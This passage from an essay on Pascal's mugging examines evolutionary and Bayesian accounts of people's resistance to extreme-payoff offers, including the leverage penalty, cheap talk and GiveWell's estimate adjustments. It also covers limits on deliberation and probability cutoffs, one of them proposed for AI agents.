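Mowshowitz's version depends on why people respond so little to numbers. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give to help a poor child called Rokia, another called Moussa, or both. On average, the students said they would give 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for both. Another 168 students, who each had 70 kronor of real money to give from, gave an average of 24.5 for one child and 21.5 for both. The second difference is fragile, because it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

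If people had discounted the second child because they doubted the claim, they should have thought their money was less likely to help. In the imaginary version, students did rate their money's chance of making a difference slightly lower for two children than for one, at 4.1 instead of 4.4 on a five-point scale. But the lower rating did not account for the smaller donations. Students' feelings did, since they felt less good about giving to two children than to one.

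Mowshowitz could reply that selection might have weakened sympathy directly, without making people suspicious. Hunger makes people eat without thinking about calories, and a limit on sympathy could similarly protect them from fraud without their thinking about it. This would reconcile his suggestion with the results but make it hard to test, because the donations would look the same if sympathy is simply strongest when people can focus on one person.

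Other findings are harder for him to explain. *Pseudoinefficacy* describes an earlier experiment in which people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 people than to one of 11,000. Neither choice offered a larger payoff, since the water could save the same number of lives in both camps. But 4,500 is about 41% of the smaller camp and less than 2% of the larger one, and helping so small a share seems to have felt futile.

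It is also unclear how often people give less to several victims than to one. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a classic experiment with 2,003 Americans, who were no more willing to help a single victim when they knew who it was. It also did not reproduce the original finding that identifying the victim mattered more for one person than for a group. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* mostly found no effect of identifying a victim on willingness to donate, though in one of its studies people gave less as the number of victims grew.

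These failures weaken the reader's claim that one child raises more money than two. They weaken Mowshowitz's argument less, because it requires only that people give about the same however many victims there are, and an appeal about many people that raises no more than an appeal about one fits that pattern. But the same result fits other explanations just as well. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) proposes that identifying victims and increasing their number affect donors through different mechanisms. The apparent single protection against muggers may therefore be several unrelated features of sympathy.

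### Other ways the feeling could have arisen

When the number is 3↑↑↑↑3, people surely reject the mugger partly because they can't grasp it. The EA Forum's *Pascal's Mugging* mentions the argument that if human brains can't adequately represent very large or very small numbers, the feeling that paying would be absurd deserves little weight. But people also refuse offers with numbers they easily understand. Bostrom's Pascal refuses when the mugger offers him ten times the value of his wallet, and people in the phantom cost experiments refused $2 and $100. Being unable to grasp a probability can also make people bolder, as it may when they buy lottery tickets.

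Selection could instead have made people avoid long shots for reasons unrelated to swindlers. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated agents that each gambled once in their lives. Each agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1, and won 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing. The average payoff was therefore always 1, but agents with a low χ took bigger risks. Agents with larger payoffs tended to have more offspring.

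If risk made no difference, the average χ should have stayed around 0.5. It rose to about 0.69 after 950 generations in populations of 100, but hardly changed in populations of several thousand. Caution also evolved in a population of 16,384 when the simulation divided it into 128 groups of 128, even if many agents moved between groups. Hintze and colleagues suggest this may explain human caution, since our ancestors may have lived in groups of about 150.

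A gamble with the same expected payoff as a safe choice can still lead to fewer expected children, especially in a small group. Suppose a group always has 100 members, and each member's share of the next generation is proportional to their payoff. Ninety-nine of them take a sure payoff of 1, and one woman gambles on a 1% chance of 100. If she wins, she has 100 of the group's 199 units, so her children fill about 50 of the 100 places. Her expected number of children is 1% of 50, or about 0.5, compared with 1 if she had played safe. In a group of 10,000, her children would fill about 99 places if she won, so her expected number of children would be about 0.99.

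She can fill at most 100 places, however large the prize, so she should never stake her only chance of having children on a gamble with less than a 1% chance of success. In effect, the size of the group caps her utility.

In the simulations, this kind of caution evolved only when the gamble was rare and had a large effect on the agent's reproduction. It could therefore explain why someone would refuse to give the mugger her life, or why a person who buys a $2 lottery ticket wouldn't bet her house, but it can't easily explain why someone would refuse to give the mugger five dollars.

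People may also learn to be suspicious as they grow up. Americans and Iranians reacted in similar ways to high wages, which suggests that the reaction is widespread, but both have experience of bargaining with strangers. Vonasch and colleagues think that young children, and people in the few cultures with no experience of markets, might not imagine phantom costs. If so, natural selection may have given people only the general abilities to guess at motives and to learn whom to trust, and suspicion of the mugger would be a by-product of those abilities. This seems the most likely version of the conjecture, because people distrust a suspicious stranger far more consistently than they avoid long shots.

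### What would an evolutionary origin justify?

Even if natural selection did make people suspicious of extreme-payoff arguments, that would explain the suspicion without showing that anyone should act on it. Evolution may also explain why sympathy fades when a second child needs help, but few people would conclude that the second child matters less.

A disposition that helped people to have more children may be wrong for someone who wants something else. Imagine 1,000 donors who can each either save one life for certain or pay for a project with a 1% chance of saving 200. They would save 1,000 lives if they all played safe, but about 2,000 if they all gambled on separate projects, because about ten projects would succeed. Gambling is therefore better for donors who care about the total. The same odds would be bad for the woman in the group of 100. A payoff of 200 would fill only 67 places,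 so a 1% chance of it would give her an expected 0.67 children. Donors who trusted a caution that had evolved in her circumstances would save fewer lives.

The feeling is also poor evidence about whether a vast offer could be genuine. No ancestor had fewer descendants because she turned down a real chance to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, so selection would have produced the same suspicion whether such offers are always false or are true once in a googol (10^100) times. For an agent with unbounded utility, that difference determines whether paying is worthwhile. The feeling might reflect how often strangers who promised a lot delivered very little. That is a good reason to distrust strangers, but the mugger can overcome that distrust by promising more.

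Someone who thinks people should pay might go further and dismiss the feeling altogether, as the EA Forum entry suggests. But if people can't be trusted to judge enormous numbers, this also casts doubt on the mugger's premise that saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives is 3↑↑↑↑3 times as good as saving one. A defender of paying could answer that this premise follows from the principle that every life counts equally, and that people can apply the principle without picturing the lives. The dispute is then about whether the principle holds however many lives are at stake, and the origin of people's feelings can't settle that.

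Mowshowitz doesn't treat an evolutionary origin as a justification either. He thinks scope insensitivity causes big mistakes and that people have to fight it, even though doing so makes them easier to mug. He also points out that scope insensitivity leaves people open to a Dutch book. Suppose a donor would pay 24.5 kronor to help Rokia, the same to help Moussa, and only 21.5 to help both. A trader could sell the donor help for each child separately, for a total of 49 kronor, and then buy back the help for both for 21.5. The donor would lose 27.5 kronor, and neither child would get anything.

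The suspicion is easier to defend by its present effects than by its evolutionary origin. Strangers who offer far too much often want something in return, and someone who refuses them avoids many frauds while missing only a few small, genuine gifts. This defence holds whether the suspicion evolved or was learned from parents. It is strongest for a person who mainly wants a decent life for herself and those close to her, because any offer can improve that life only so much.

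## What can further deliberation find, and when should it stop?

Extra thought is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a woman is about to hand a mugger $5, and an hour's thought has a 1 in 10 chance of showing her that she would be wasting it. The hour is worth at most 50 cents to her. If nothing she could discover would make her keep the money, the hour is worth nothing for this decision.

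She pays when p × V > c, so further deliberation is useful only if it lowers p, lowers V, or finds something the calculation left out.

### Is a bigger promise harder to believe?

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares Bostrom's mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. Pascal goes first when he tells the mugger that his probability is 1 in 10^16, and the mugger then only has to name a payoff above 10^16.

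According to Baumann, Pascal shouldn't have given every promise the same probability. The mugger hadn't objected when Pascal called a promise of 20,000 livres less credible than a promise of 100.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* replies that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount. It is harder to raise 20,000 livres than 100, but a man who can create happy days at will may find a quadrillion as easy as ten. So the probability that he delivers should depend on whether he has the magic, not on how much he promises. This is only partly convincing, because some magicians might be able to create a thousand days but not a quadrillion, which would make the larger promise less credible. Neither side shows how fast the probability falls as the promise grows, and the mugger's argument is blocked only if it falls at least as fast.

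Hiller and Hasan imagine Pascal trying to settle this by giving the mugger a formula. He says the chance of receiving x promised days is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000), so any promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising x days is 1 in 2^x. Averaged over every possible promise, the offer is then worth about two billionths of a day.

The mugger then introduces his Boss, who can arrange for 2^x other muggers to make the same promise of x days. The 2^x muggers offset the 1 in 2^x chance, so each possible value of x now adds almost a millionth of a day once x is large, and the total over all values is infinite. Pascal gives the story about the Boss only one chance in 10^18, but an infinite total divided by 10^18 is still infinite. He finally picks a formula whose probabilities fall exponentially, and the mugger complains that he chose it just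 to save his wallet. The complaint is fair, because if Pascal would accept a formula only because it lets him refuse, he hasn't learned anything about the mugger.

### The leverage penalty

The leverage penalty gives Pascal a reason to doubt the mugger that doesn't depend on wanting to keep his wallet. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky uses Robin Hanson's idea to calculate the penalty. Suppose that at most ten people can share control over any event, and that at most ten events can settle a person's fate. Then a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/V chance of controlling the fates of V people.

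The leverage penalty makes the size of the promise irrelevant, but it doesn't make the promise worthless. If p is exactly 1/V, the mugger is offering one life in expectation for $5, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines an agent who haggles by asking the mugger to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times as likely to be true, so she still expects to save one life, but for a penny instead of $5. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses, which makes the promise worth much less than one life.

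*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the leverage penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about ordinary problems. A solution to global warming might affect trillions of future people, so the chance that anyone alive today can bring it about would start at around one in trillions. It also objects that the counting argument fails if the universe contains infinitely many people, because then everyone could affect V others.

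Ordinary evidence can answer the first objection. Yudkowsky considers a future containing 10^80 centuries of life, whose fate depends on the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far. The penalty gives anyone a chance of about 10^−68 of being one of those humans. Overcoming that improbability takes only about 226 bits of evidence, the amount in a record of 226 coin tosses, and looking around a room provides far more.

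An agent would need more than 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome odds of one in a googolplex. If her eyes supplied a million bits a second, this would take nearly 10^77 times the age of the universe. Yudkowsky imagines her as a physicist whose colleague finds a simple set of equations that explains dark energy and fits all the data. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on people alive today. She must reject the equations for the same reason that she rejects the mugger, and no experiment could change her mind.

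An agent can also apply the penalty more mildly. Suppose the mugger promises 3↑↑↑3 lives and tears open the sky, and the agent thinks this sight is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. She raises her probability from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, which makes the promise worth a billion lives in expectation, and pays. She would have done the same if he had promised 3↑↑↑4. Her response depends on the evidence and not on the number of lives promised, which seems sensible, but she pays while practically certain that he is lying.

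Yudkowsky finds that suspicious. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that he had been wrong to give the story such a low probability. Like Mowshowitz, he accepts this inconsistency as a result of limited computing power. But he would change his mind only if the sky really opened, so he would not pay a mugger who merely asked him to imagine it. On this view, thinking harder about the story cannot replace evidence that it is true.

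### What does the mugger's number tell her?

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that how much such messages can convey depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. The mugger wants the listener's money whether or not he has magic powers. If people who promised 10^20 lives got paid more often than people who promised 10^10, frauds and magicians alike would promise 10^20, and the listener would learn nothing from the number. Once listeners have allowed for this, all the numbers that speakers actually use must work equally well, so a listener does no better by considering the number than by ignoring it.

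A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* argued informally that once a number is too large to check, it becomes irrelevant. Another replied that a large enough promise still outweighs the agent's doubt if the agent's confidence falls only with the square root of the amount promised.

The cheap-talk result doesn't fully answer this reply. It shows that the mugger's number adds nothing to what the agent already believed, but what she already believed may be enough to make her pay. Suppose that before the mugger said anything, she thought there was a 10^−30 chance that a stranger who asked her for money controlled the fate of 10^60 people and would save them if she paid. Paying him is then worth 10^30 expected lives to her even if he doesn't name a number. The result also assumes that a real magician would want the money as much as a fraud does. A magician who mainly wanted to save people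 might care whether she believed the truth.

Hiller and Hasan think that asking for the wallet is evidence against the mugger, because anyone who could grant quadrillions of happy days would hardly bother with 10 livres. If a magician would ask for a wallet one time in a million and an ordinary swindler one time in a thousand, the request divides the odds that the mugger is a magician by 1,000. Pascal should then trust him less than he would trust a silent stranger. But the request lowers the odds only once, so the mugger can offset it by promising 1,000 times as many happy days.

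### Why a rough estimate shouldn't be taken literally

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that people who give in to the mugger treat a very rough estimate as if it were precise. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The website BeerAdvocate makes a similar adjustment by, in effect, adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. With the same formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

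Karnofsky corrects claims about the value of an act in a similar way. The agent starts with a prior, based on how much her acts usually achieve. It follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular act has a value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the estimate, giving each a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

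adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

The adjusted value is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and 0.001 when X is 1,000. Beyond X = 1, a bigger claim lowers the adjusted value, because the error grows with the claim and the estimate gets less weight. The agent should therefore worry more about a threat to harm one person than about a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3 people.

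Further investigation can help a good claim. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* considers K independent, equally rough estimates that all come out to X. The adjusted value is then KX / (K + X²), which is highest when X is the square root of K.

| Claimed value X | One estimate, error X | 100 estimates that agree, error X each | One estimate, error √X |
|---|---|---|---|
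| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.999 |

Someone who went over the mugger's argument a hundred times would use the same assumptions each time, so she would not be making a hundred separate estimates. Karnofsky recommends looking for places where a charity's story could turn out to be false. A donor can do this by checking the charity's results, but Pascal has nothing he can check in the mugger's story.

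The last column reflects a doubt raised in a comment by the philosopher Toby Ord, who thought the error should grow with the estimate, but perhaps only as X/2 or √X. With √X, the adjusted value approaches 1 rather than 0, which is still too low to justify paying a mugger who asks for more than 1. Karnofsky replied that the error must grow in proportion to X if every rough estimate is equally likely to be completely wrong.

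### What if the prior has a heavy tail?

Carl Shulman, another commenter, objected to using a normal distribution (a bell curve) as the prior. Under that prior, fewer than one charity in tens of thousands is more than 4 standard deviations better than the typical one, and only about one in hundreds of billions is better by more than 7. Yet vaccinating people in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Someone who really held this prior could never believe that smallpox vaccination did as much good as it did, because, like Yudkowsky's physicist, she would always think a hoax or a mistake more likely.

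Shulman also argued that the normal prior implies that humanity has no long future. If humanity had one, tracking dangerous asteroids would have been an extraordinarily good use of money, and under the prior almost nothing can be that good. He called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and thought it implausible.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should use a normal prior for the number of lives saved. He had chosen it for simplicity, and he said the broad conclusion should still hold even with a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common.

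How the adjusted value changes as the claim grows depends on how heavy the prior's tail is. Suppose the error is still X, and the prior is symmetric around zero, so that very good and very bad acts are equally common. If the chance of an act being worth more than V falls faster than 1/V, the adjusted value still falls towards zero as the claim grows. If the chance falls in proportion to 1/V, as with the Cauchy distribution, the adjusted value levels off, at about 0.95 in the Cauchy case. If the chance falls only in proportion to 1/√V, the adjusted value grows roughly with the square root of X, so the mugger can always win by promising more.

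The error in the estimate matters just as much. GiveWell also worked out the adjustment for an agent who is uncertain about orders of magnitude. Suppose her prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the error in any estimate, however large the estimate, has a standard deviation of three. She should then divide the exponent of a claim by ten. A claim of 10^60 shrinks to a median estimate of 10^6, a huge correction, but a claim of 10^600 still leaves 10^60.

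Karnofsky's adjustment therefore works well for a donor comparing charities, who can form a reasonable prior from what other charities have achieved. It defeats the mugger only if the agent's prior already gives enormous payoffs a low enough probability and her doubts grow fast enough as the promised payoff increases. Deliberation may persuade her that both conditions hold, but the formula assumes them.

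### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

The agent may also have overlooked what could happen if she refuses. In the dialogue by Hiller and Hasan, a stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal turns him down and that one of his companions then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he can't explain why it is less likely than his own offer. Pascal had been comparing a vast reward for paying with nothing for refusing, because the mugger had drawn his attention only to the reward for paying.

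Hiller and Hasan say Pascal may ignore a remote possibility only if he can pair it with an equally likely and equally good one on the other side of the decision. He can't ignore the small harm his driving does to the climate, since staying at home has no matching harm. He also can't ignore the chance that the mugger will knock him out, even if he divides it into a quadrillion tiny chances, one for each instant a blow could land, because moving away reduces every one of them.

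The mugger can reply that he is standing there and has given his word. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Pascal's Muggle*. Even if saving and killing had been exactly equally likely before the mugger spoke, he said "save", and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if he were equally likely to say this whether paying would save people or kill them. Suppose paying has a 10^−20 chance of saving 10^60 people, and the chance that it kills as many is smaller by just one part in a quadrillion. The two chances then differ by 10^−35, so paying saves 10^25 lives in expectation.

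Hiller and Hasan could answer that asking for the wallet counts against the mugger, so the difference might favour refusing. But then an agent with unbounded utility should go to any length to refuse. If somebody threatened to shoot her unless she paid the mugger, she ought to choose death. Hiller and Hasan's argument leads to sensible choices only if the two sides balance almost perfectly. They say that Pascal has no reason to think one side better, but that doesn't give him a reason to think them exactly equal.

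Pairing possibilities can also give conflicting results when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose the remote rewards for paying have expected values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, and the rewards for refusing have the same values. If Pascal pairs equal values, they cancel. But if he pairs the 2 for paying with the 1 for refusing, the 4 with the 2, and the 8 with the 4, paying comes out ahead in every pair and its total lead is infinite. Pairing equal values is the natural choice, but it isn't mathematically necessary.

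Looking for opposite possibilities is still useful because it is quick and, when the stakes are ordinary, we can decide based on the known downsides if the possibilities roughly balance.

### What if the argument itself is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report really gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

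P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

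An error rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same reasoning to physics experiments, notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk. The chance of a mistake in calculating such a figure is far larger than the figure itself.

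This makes it harder for an agent to justify refusing by deliberating. Suppose the leverage penalty convinces her that the mugger's chance of saving a googolplex people is one in a googolplex. If she also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the penalty is a mistake, and would otherwise put the probability at 10^−16, her overall probability should be about 10^−19. That is high enough to make the promise overwhelmingly attractive again. More doubt about her reasons for dismissing the mugger would strengthen his case further.

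In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's mugger uses this against him by asking whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't, but denies that his fallibility can raise the probability of every story someone might tell, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. For example, 10^30 incompatible stories can't all have a probability of 10^−19. So an agent needs some reason to take a particular story seriously before she worries about being overconfident. Yudkowsky thinks there must be a condition of this kind but doesn't say what it is.

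The argument for paying may also be wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal says he sees no flaw in the mathematics, and there is none. Any mistake must therefore be in the theory, which is expected utility with no upper limit, or in the model, which is the mugger's story with its probability of 10^−16.

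Finding that a mistake is likely doesn't settle what to do. Suppose Pascal becomes 99.9% sure that the argument for paying is flawed, and that if it is, he would lose his wallet for nothing. The offer is now worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 happy days, less than the wallet, so he refuses. But if the mugger multiplies the promise by 10,000, it is worth 1,000 happy days and Pascal pays. Doubts about the theory are harder to handle this way, because a theory with a ceiling on utility wouldn't measure those days on the same scale. If he multiplies probabilities by values anyway, the theory that allows the largest numbers will determine his choice.

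GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to combining all of an agent's doubts into one probability and then acting on it as usual. It favours more hesitation when the reasoning for an act is less certain, even if the final probability is the same. This is close to the suspicion heuristic and leaves open the same question of how long to hesitate.

### The value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off in expectation, since at worst she can ignore it. Thinking isn't free, though, and Good also argued that a rational agent should allow for its cost. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991 for programs that have to decide what to calculate next. Leaving out some detail, the value of a computation is

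expected utility of the act chosen after it − expected utility of the act she would choose now − cost of the time

The program keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, and then acts. A chess program, for example, should stop analysing when one move is so far ahead that more analysis is unlikely to change its choice. Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so Russell and Wefald used quick approximations, such as treating each step as the last before the program acts.

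This rule helps to explain Karnofsky's complaint, in GiveWell's post, that people who take expected values literally would rarely find sceptical inquiry worth paying for, even when they are staking a lot on thin evidence. His example is an attempt to control the weather. Suppose a town's scheme has a 10% chance of working and would be worth 10,000 if it worked, while spending the money on roads would be worth 10. A study could settle whether the scheme works, but it would use up 5% of the budget. The town's expected value is 1,000 without the study and 0.95 × (0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 10), or about 959, with it. So the town skips the study and starts the scheme, despite the 90% chance that it will fail.

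### How the mugger can take her time

An agent with unbounded utility has little reason to think further just to avoid losing her wallet, but further thought can look almost infinitely valuable if it might improve her chance of getting the reward.

Suppose Pascal has 15,000 happy days left. If he gives them all up to study the mugger's offer, he has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way to double the probability of the reward, from 10^−16 to 2 × 10^−16. That chance is worth 10^−6 × 10^−16 × V days, where V is the number of happy days the mugger promises. For the 10^18 days that Bostrom's mugger promises, the search is worth 10^−4 days, or about nine seconds. If the mugger promises more than 1.5 × 10^26 days, the search is worth more than the 15,000 days Pascal would give up.

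If a line of thought has a chance r of raising the probability p of a payoff V by an amount q, it is worth r × q × V. When V has no limit, this can outweigh any amount of time spent thinking. Under the suspicion heuristic, Pascal keeps his wallet while he thinks, but he loses time. That is still exploitation if the mugger wants him out of the way, perhaps because they are competing for the same job. If Pascal's thinking fails to raise p, the mugger can keep him thinking by promising more.

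Hiller and Hasan show how such an evening might go. The mugger admits that Pascal could keep his wallet by revising his probabilities each time he hears about a new power of the Boss. Pascal says he might do that, but would more likely walk away.

Pascal can't stop under the test that Ord and colleagues suggest either. They say a remaining doubt is acceptable if it is small enough compared with the stakes, and that independent arguments can reduce it. If each argument against the mugger has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, and the arguments fail independently, then 20 of them leave a doubt of 10^−60. That reduces the expected value of a promise of 10^60 lives to one life. Pascal would need more than 10^98 such arguments to do the same for a promise of a googolplex lives.

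The repairs that stop the agent from paying also stop him from deliberating forever. If his utility is capped at 10^18 days, the search is never worth more than nine seconds. Karnofsky's normal prior also limits deliberation. After one rough estimate claims a value of 1,000, even learning the act's exact value would be worth only about 0.4, because the agent is almost sure that the value lies within a few units of zero. A claim of a million wouldn't raise this figure. GiveWell says that a very high initial estimate can make further investigation more worthwhile, but under this prior the gain has a limit.

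### Setting a time limit in advance

An agent without such a repair can set a limit on her deliberation time before she hears any offer. The limit has to depend on the amount requested, not the promised payoff, or the mugger could raise it by promising more. If her time is worth $30 an hour, she might spend at most ten minutes, or $5 worth of time, considering a request for $5.

Her own experience could help her choose the limit. Suppose that among 100 dubious requests for $100, she identified 60 as frauds after ten minutes of thought and 70 after an hour. The extra 50 minutes saved her $100 in each of ten cases, an average of $10 per request, or $12 an hour. If her time is worth more than that, she should stop after ten minutes. These figures leave out the chance of a vast reward because including it would make the limit useless.

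Limiting the time spent on each offer isn't enough if many people make offers. At ten minutes each, forty muggers a day could take up almost seven hours. A person can avoid this by thinking once about each kind of offer and keeping her answer until she gets new evidence. A bigger number isn't new evidence, because any fraud could have named it, but a hole appearing in the sky would be.

She also has to apply the same standard for stopping to both answers. If she keeps looking until she finds a reason to refuse, she will end up refusing almost everything. Suppose each hour of thought has a 10% chance of producing a plausible but mistaken objection to a sound argument. Over 20 hours, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one. A fixed limit reduces this danger because she can't extend the search until she gets the answer she wants.

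Setting a limit doesn't change the result of an unbounded expected utility calculation. After ten minutes, a large enough promised payoff will still make an eleventh minute of deliberation seem worthwhile, and she knew this when she set the limit. She has to treat the limit as a constraint on the calculation and accept that she will sometimes stop when the calculation favors continuing.

The limit also doesn't settle what she should do when the time is up, which Rupert's rule leaves open. If Bostrom's Pascal has found no reason to change his numbers and acts on them, the heuristic has only delayed payment by ten minutes. If he refuses, he needs another reason, such as a policy of refusing such offers or a rule that 10^−16 is too small a probability to count.

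## Is an agent that ignores tiny probabilities safe from exploitation?

An agent who turns down every extreme-payoff argument once her thinking time is up has in effect adopted a probability cutoff. She treats the chance that Bostrom's mugger will deliver as zero, so he can't get her wallet. But ignoring small probabilities gives other people new ways to exploit her.

### Why ignore a tiny probability?

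Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a coin toss on behalf of everyone on Earth. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a vast number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head across 20 million offers is one in a googolplex, but Satan can make the prize large enough that Pascal accepts every time. Humanity then almost certainly suffers for a billion years. The usual long-run defence of expected utility fails here, because refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better in the long run too.

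Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed his cutoff in response to the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. With that threshold, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth about $13.

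Kosonen reports that Smith argued in 2014 that an agent may ignore very small probabilities, and that Monton argued in 2019 that she should. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. Bostrom's Pascal would keep his wallet under this threshold, because he put the chance that the mugger would deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. If he had put it at 1 in a quadrillion, he would still have lost the wallet.

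Monton accepts that no threshold is objectively correct and lets each person choose one. Kosonen finds this reasonable for people deciding what they prefer for themselves, but less so for people judging which outcomes are morally better.

### A threshold based on the chance of malfunction

Razdan proposes a less arbitrary threshold in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on designing AI agents that nobody can exploit with extreme payoffs. An agent would ignore any hypothesis less probable than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning or perception, such as a hardware fault or a hallucination. Engineers could estimate the probability of such a failure from the failure rates of the agent's parts. Razdan suggests it might be 10^−10 or less for a well-designed system.

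Suppose the agent gives the mugger's story a probability of 10^−16. A malfunction is a million times more probable before any evidence comes in, and it could produce any evidence that seems to support the mugger. Razdan concludes that no evidence could make the story more credible than a malfunction, so the agent can leave the story out of its calculations.

This argument works only if the evidence is as likely given a malfunction as it is given that the story is true, which is often not the case. Any particular pair of results in two successive Powerball draws has a chance of about 1 in 8.5 × 10^16, far below 10^−10. But an agent that reads the results should usually believe them, because a malfunction could have shown it any other pair instead. Evidence can therefore raise a hypothesis's probability from below the threshold to above it.

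Razdan's threshold also falls as the agent becomes more reliable. Razdan suggests that several agents deciding together could safely consider smaller probabilities than one agent could. If three agents each have an independent 10^−10 chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10^−20. As a committee, they would then have to consider a mugger with a 10^−16 chance of being honest, whom each would have ignored alone. If their utility is unbounded, the mugger can get their money by promising a large enough payoff.

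A mugger can also try to convince the agent that the probability of his payoff is above the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no upper limit, any sure payoff is still worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger one. So once the mugger has persuaded the agent that there is about a 1 in 91,000 chance he is genuine, he can again ask for whatever he likes. A cutoff is an improvement because he must first establish that much credibility, but it doesn't limit what he can take after that.

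### A bet on a die

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a simple method of exploiting an agent with a cutoff. Suppose she ignores any chance of 1 in 20 or less. A friend offers to roll a twenty-sided die and pay her a cent if it lands on any number from 1 to 19. If it lands on 20, she must pay him a huge sum, say $1 million. Since she treats the twentieth face as impossible, she thinks she is getting a free cent. But her expected loss is

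1/20 × $1,000,000 − 19/20 × $0.01 = $49,999.99.

She will agree to as many rolls as the friend likes, and after 14 she has probably lost at least $1 million. The friend profits because she gives too little weight to an improbable loss, whereas the mugger's victim gives too much weight to an improbable gain.

In reply to a similar objection, Smith and Monton argue that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The chance of rolling at least one 20 in 100 rolls is 99.4%, so she would refuse a series of 100. But this doesn't help if the friend offers her only one roll and then finds another agent like her. If he plays once with each of 1,000 such agents, he can expect to pay out $9.50 and collect $50 million.

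Lowering the threshold helps more if there is a limit to what the agent can lose. If there is no limit, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* is right that it doesn't help, because the friend can use a die with more faces. But with Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, a friend who pays a cent per roll profits on average only if the agent can lose more than $20 trillion, which nobody has. So a very low threshold protects a person with ordinary savings from this game, though it might not protect an agent responsible for all of humanity.

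Alternatively, Smith's threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, in which case the agent would count the twentieth face and refuse the bet. But Bostrom's mugger also offers such a gamble, because he either keeps his promise or doesn't. If the agent counts every probability in these cases, she has to pay him.

### One risk, several descriptions

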